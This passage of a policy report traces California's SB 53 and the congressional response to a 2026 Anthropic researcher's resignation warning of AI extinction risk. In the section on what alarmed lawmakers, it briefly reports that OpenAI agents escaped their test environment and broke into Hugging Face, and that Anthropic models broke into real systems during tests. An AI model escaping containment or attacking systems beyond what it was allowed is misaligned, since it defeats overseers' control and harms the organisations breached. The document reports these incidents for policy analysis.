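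The bill moved away from the working group's advice as companies objected. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and protected contractors who reported dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of both provisions among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener also accepted a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Outside checks were among the working group's firmest recommendations, but its authority was not enough to keep the audit requirement in the bill.

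Even so, SB 53 wrote into law some of the fears that experts had publicised. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The committee's analysis quotes the 2023 extinction statement and cites *AI 2027* in a footnote about when AI might match people at most cognitive tasks. Because the committee published this analysis after legislators had largely settled the text, it can't show that either publication influenced the law, only that legislative staff at least knew of them.

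Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both used the working group's report. Anthropic wrote that the bill put into practice the report's principle of "trust but verify". Three business associations quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size to argue that the bill ignored dangerous models from smaller developers. Because the experts had declined to endorse or oppose any bill, each side could present itself as following their advice.

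The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. It approved the final version by 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. The Office of the Governor of California said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law built on the report, and the group's three leaders said in the same release that it moved the state towards their principles. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom's hope of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", which closely resembles a phrase in the report. Newsom had good reason to credit experts he had chosen himself, but these statements, together with the provisions that match the report, are much better evidence of influence than the order of events alone.

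### Did quiet advice succeed where open dispute failed?

SB 53 was a far easier bill to sign than SB 1047, so the different outcomes don't show that public argument among experts led to the 2024 veto or that commissioned advice got SB 53 signed. SB 53 mostly required companies to publish what they were doing, and Anthropic said that many leading developers, including itself, already followed these practices. Newsom might have signed such a bill in 2024 without any report, and he might have vetoed SB 1047 again in 2025, even though its compulsory audits came closer to the experts' view of outside checks.

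Newsom's objection to SB 1047's focus on large models supports this reading. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and imposes its fullest duties only on companies with high revenue, so it too could miss a dangerous model from a small developer, yet he signed it. Either the threshold was never his decisive objection, or it mattered less to him once the duties were light.

The public dispute over SB 1047 also helped the quieter process that followed. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. He agreed publicly that California needed safety rules, which made it awkward for him to reject every later bill. He set up the working group as his alternative to the bill he vetoed, so its report might not have existed without the dispute. Wiener reused parts of SB 1047 in SB 53, such as a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. Anthropic said it had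 considered the lessons of SB 1047 before supporting SB 53.

Federal policy had changed too. Newsom's veto message had cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. By September 2025 the Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order and renamed the institute. Newsom's office gave the lack of federal legislation as a reason for SB 53.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, which allows a rough check on what the report contributed. According to the committee's comparison, SB 53 required transparency reports on released models and internal channels for employees to raise concerns, and the RAISE Act required neither. The California experts had recommended both. New York's bill was stricter in other ways, giving companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allowing fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The report may therefore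 have added some disclosure requirements to California's law, but it did not make the law stricter than New York's overall.

### Auditing laws and a private group chat

SB 53 left out auditing, but in September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues had signed a public letter supporting SB 813 as the most responsive and well-designed model so far. The signers included all four people who wrote the 2024 letter for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Their public support evidently does not prevent a bill from becoming law, though this sequence can't show that it helped.

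Legislators also worked on AI policy in private. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes "Frontier AI Legislators", a Signal group chat founded by Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Its nine members came from seven states and included Wiener and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53. All were Democrats, in keeping with the growing partisanship of AI policy.

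The members shared and adapted bill language, and compared what lobbyists told them, which Bores said sometimes differed from state to state. Monique Priestley, a state representative from Vermont, told Axios that the group made her feel less intimidated about working on bills that large companies would fight. A provision can spread between states this way without a hearing, letter or news story recording it. The members may well have read Bengio's and Li's public arguments, but they copied text from colleagues they trusted.

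The group also affected what went into the RAISE Act. Bores and his co-sponsor thought the bill's section on third-party audits had become too weak. Other members of the group worried that lobbyists would treat the section as the most any state should require, which was part of the reason the sponsors removed it and saved the idea for another bill. Someone comparing drafts might reasonably conclude from the removal that the industry had won. Bores was running for Congress when he gave this account, so he had a reason to present a concession as a strategy, and outsiders can't read the group's messages to check.

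## The September 2026 resignation and the response in Congress

In the same month that Newsom signed California's auditing bills, Jacob Coxon, a little-known Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned the public that AI might kill everyone. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. By 4 December Congress had passed no law in response, although Democrats had won control of both chambers in November.

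### Coxon's post and how far it spread

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon published seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. He had done this work mostly at OpenAI, and for a few months at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private.

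Coxon did not reveal any company secrets. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile in Hindustan Times, says he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. Senators who had followed the 2023 AI Insight Forums would have learned little from his post.

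The profile also says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Coxon came across at school, helped shape his worldview. The ideas in a popular book may therefore have reached Congress indirectly, about a decade later, through a previously unknown reader.

Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), Hubinger also called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent unless governments regulated more strictly or companies slowed down together. Marcus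 Williams, who monitored AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Meet Jacob Coxon*). These are personal judgements, and the gap between them suggests how uncertain they are.

At this stage the public saw other insiders endorse the warning, but little debate. Disagreement became visible over the following days. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

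The post passed the 100 million views that news reports often cited. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI, which implies about 6 million for Leike's. Later reports put the total at just over 170 million, so nearly all the views seem to have come in the first five days. The number of people who saw the post may be lower, because X can count the same user more than once.

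The press picked up the story almost at once. Coxon had his own Wikipedia article the day after he posted (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*).

### Calls for action in Congress

On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a regulatory agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times), another *Wall Street Journal* report, lists these proposals and several more from the same day.

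The companies also saw an opportunity, since a company that helps write the rules may get ones it can accept. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that day that "the AI policy window is open, for now", and that OpenAI intended to use it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon, who had called the race to build more advanced systems a gamble, "much more than I disagree with him". But as paddo points out, Amodei was still planning to build such systems.

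Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier model testing, Chinese access to chips, and AI-enabled cyber-attacks. The House had only four working days left before its members went home to campaign for the November elections.

On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders urging them to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the letter, and Common Dreams published part of it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate that same day to pass his bill for a "kill switch", a way for companies to shut down their AI systems. He wanted to use unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. *Congress' AI safety window is closing*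 (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections.

### A closed briefing and a voluntary accord

Sanders held his briefing behind closed doors on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names the announced speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Coxon's post had helped prompt the briefing, but Sanders chose better-known experts to brief Congress.

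Kennedy was the only Republican senator who attended, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026), which relays an NBC report. Nobody gave sworn testimony or kept a transcript, so outsiders know about the discussion only from what participants told reporters. Kennedy's plan for his bill was already in the news early that morning, before he could have heard the speakers.

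Hinton made his main point in public anyway. When reporters asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026)). He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". The briefing let legislators ask questions privately and brought Hinton new publicity, but its value was limited because few Republicans attended. A Republican who privately doubted the party's position would have had to be seen attending an event organised by Sanders.

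The White House took a different approach. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he and President Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with six executives: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

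The accord is the closest the federal government came to a decision that autumn, but it counts as a stated position because no company had to obey it. It also fit what Johnson and Trump already wanted. Johnson had said two weeks earlier that AI companies could "self-police", and Trump encouraged the same thing. The publicity may explain why the executives came to the White House when they did, but it doesn't seem to have changed the president's view of regulation.

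Six executives with very different views could all sign the text. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, while Huang and Zuckerberg opposed a broad slowdown. The text was easier to agree on because it required little of anyone, as was true of the 2023 extinction statement.

### Resistance in both parties

Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". In a post on 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

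Johnson argued that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race with China. He also said that Congress was less qualified to write rules for AI than the people developing it. This second argument relies on the companies' judgment, but several of their leaders were saying they needed help to slow down.

Other Republicans distrusted the companies instead, including two quoted in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026). Troy Downing, a Montana congressman who had founded a software company, said that any executive predicting doom could stop the work in his own firm, "so there's something else going on there". Critics had made the same argument in 2023. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected large companies of wanting government to suppress their smaller competitors. In their view, Amodei's agreement with Coxon made the warning less credible,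 because Amodei might profit from regulation.

Downing's objection applies less well to Coxon, who had quit. It also overlooks the 2023 pause letter's point that a company acting alone may only lose its lead. But suspicion of the executives' motives gave Republicans a reason to reject the warning without judging whether the danger was real.

Some Republicans disagreed with their leaders. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted industry to regulate itself first. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House AI task force, said that "the sooner we can act, the better". He read Trump's comments as a warning about excessive regulation, not a rejection of all oversight.

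The senior Democrat on one House committee was also unpersuaded, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who came with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. This is direct evidence that an alarming public claim can reduce an expert's influence on a legislator, though it is only one person's remark. The same lawmaker still supported creating a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the existing committees, because it could learn about AI and spare the lawmaker's own staff the work.

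### Who helped publicise the warning?

Doubts about Coxon's independence began within a day. The conservative outlet Townhall reported in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) that three prominent AI safety advocates, including Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, had reposted him within 15 minutes. It also reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds work on AI risk. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profit organisations.

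Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley and politics, made a more specific claim on 24 September, reporting that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and has advised MIRI. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes the evidence as two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post.

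That same day, the Fox News host Bret Baier had asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered, "Not at all." If the report is right, his answer was at best incomplete.

The evidence for joint planning of the post is weaker than the evidence for help with interviews after it went viral. SmokingJoe's forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reproduces an announcement by Pirate Wires, which cites a single source for the claim that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) repeats the claim as fact without mentioning that it came from one source.

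Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, and only then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. He told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' questions.

The firm's other clients make it harder to attribute the episode to one faction. They include the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the Stanford institute that Fei-Fei Li co-directed. Li had opposed California's SB 1047. Even if DEY. planned everything, that would not show whether Coxon's warning was right, as Asianet Newsable also notes.

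In late November, Wilcox (2026) used the allegation in an opinion article urging the new Congress to resist Anthropic's proposals. It is much less clear whether the allegation changed any legislator's position. Cruz had shared the doubts about Coxon in the same few days that he called the danger "scary stuff" on television and said he hoped for progress on a safety bill.

### What lawmakers said had alarmed them

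Coxon posted less than two months after the most serious known incident involving AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own models breaking into real systems during tests.

Several lawmakers cited these incidents when explaining their actions. Beyer and his co-signers called the Hugging Face attack a turning point. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to Altman about the attack on 9 September, and Hawley announced an investigation by his subcommittee. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, presented a bill that would help organisations identify and cut off "rogue" AI agents on their networks. Obernolte spoke of recent "warning shots".

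Sanders cited Coxon in his invitation to the briefing, according to RedState. Beyer mentioned both causes in his own post, referring to cyber-attacks and to "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" at AI companies. Those warnings could include a letter that AI company employees signed in July, but Beyer did not name it.

The incidents therefore explain the content of many responses better than Coxon's post does. The timing suggests that the post still had some influence, because Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI the day after it appeared, nearly two months after the attack. They may have written because of the attack but been prompted by the post to do so then. But investigators' reports on the break-in had come out only in August, while Congress was in recess, so some of these letters might have been sent in September anyway.

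Coxon's warning was also connected to the attack. In his thread, he cited the Hugging Face incident as one of those that had made an agreement among American companies more feasible, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. Without the attack, he would have had a weaker case and perhaps a smaller audience.

Some of the proposals predated the post. House Democrats Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before to discuss a select committee on AI. In early August, the administration had introduced a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models.

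A Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, built on legislation they had advanced in the previous Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz together on the bill. That overstates the post's effect on at least Klobuchar and Thune. Cruz's support is more striking, because he had tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost a Senate vote on it by 99 to 1. But wanting to limit state laws could also have given him a reason to support a federal one.

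The election campaign gave Democrats a reason to speak out beyond any real concern they had about AI. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing.

Voters were also angry about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, partly because of their effect on electricity prices. The only AI-related bill that Johnson planned to bring to the House floor in its last week concerned data centres. It responded to that anger, whereas no comparable local group was asking for tests of frontier models.

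### Why this warning travelled further

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the same danger, and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, but neither departure prompted so many proposals in Congress so quickly. Commentators have offered several explanations for the difference. No one has properly tested any of them in this case, though experiments on other subjects are relevant to one.

One possible explanation is that people found Coxon more sincere because he left Anthropic before receiving any shares. He had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Free Press Journal reports that earlier researchers who quit over safety had usually worked for years and already owned theirs. This explanation is untested, and Coxon did keep shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, then promised a few days later to give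 their whole value to AI safety organisations (The Standard, 2026). That dispute came two months after his post, so it can't have affected how far the post spread.

The News International instead credits the colleagues who confirmed the warning within hours, making it hard for lawmakers to dismiss as activism. This explanation is plausible but untested. Insiders had already expressed agreement in the 2023 extinction statement, but Hubinger's reply went further because he endorsed an accusation against his own employer.

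Coxon told his own story in plain words, which may also have mattered. The only experimental support for this comes from the emails to legislators about addiction, in which senders did better with their own stories than with someone else's. Nobody has compared Coxon's account with the same claims in an impersonal report.

The *Wall Street Journal* profile suggests that Coxon "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments that had not caught the world's attention separately. If so, almost any credible insider might have had the same effect that month. This explanation is untested, and one case isn't enough to tell whether something about Coxon himself mattered.

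His critics point to organised promotion, and well-connected advocates can help a post get its first readers. But organisations with press contacts also promoted the letters of 2023, so promotion alone does not explain why this warning spread further. Researchers could test part of this claim by tracing who reposted Coxon and Leike in the first hours and how many readers each account brought, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

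Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the *Wall Street Journal* that most politicians had never before heard from an actual researcher. This is doubtful for the Senate, because most senators had been at the first AI Insight Forum in 2023, which AI researchers also attended. It may be true of many House members, who had fewer such meetings.

### Where the proposals stood after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two, the poll can't show how many voters cared about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills.

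The table sorts the main federal responses by level of uptake and gives the latest reported state of each by 4 December.

| Response | Level of uptake | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing with Hinton | Attention | Took place on 16 September |
| Letters to OpenAI from Hawley and Blumenthal | Attention | Sent on 9 September, with a subcommittee investigation announced |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House | Attention | Formed in November by members of both parties |
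| Letter from Beyer and nine others | Stated position | House leaders did not pass the legislation it requested |
| Select committee on AI | Stated position | Undecided, with some incoming House committee leaders opposed |
| White House accord | Stated position | Signed on 29 September, voluntary |
| Klobuchar–Thune bill on catastrophic risks | Stated position | Text still unpublished in mid-September, not law |
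| Obernolte–Trahan bill on safety frameworks | Formal proposal | Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on government testing | Formal proposal | Not law |
| Kill-switch bills by Lieu and Moran, and by Kennedy | Formal proposal | Not law |
| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Formal proposal | Not law |

The federal response produced no binding decision. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. In December, AP found that Congress still had no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final law.

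The new caucus has more than two dozen members, including Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus is an informal group and cannot approve legislation, but it could keep members interested after press coverage fades.

Some of the Democrats about to lead existing committees lobbied against the plan for a select committee, which would take work away from theirs. They may be worried about AI and still not want to give up their authority over it. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not said whether he supported a joint committee of the two chambers.

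The election also changed the bill that Obernolte had written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The original would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill, and it adds audits of companies that use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes. Democrats no longer needed Republican votes to pass the bill in the House, so they could ask for more, but they risked losing bipartisan support that might help it later.

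Democrats would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 votes, four more than they will have. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Sanders's ban therefore seems very unlikely to pass, while incident reporting or a kill switch controlled by companies has a better chance.

A proposal to restrict sales of advanced chips to China attracted support from both parties' leaders much faster. In November a national-security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to these sales, and by the end of the month Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so supporters did not need a separate vote. They could also present the restrictions as a way to compete with China, the reason Johnson had given in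 September for not slowing AI down.
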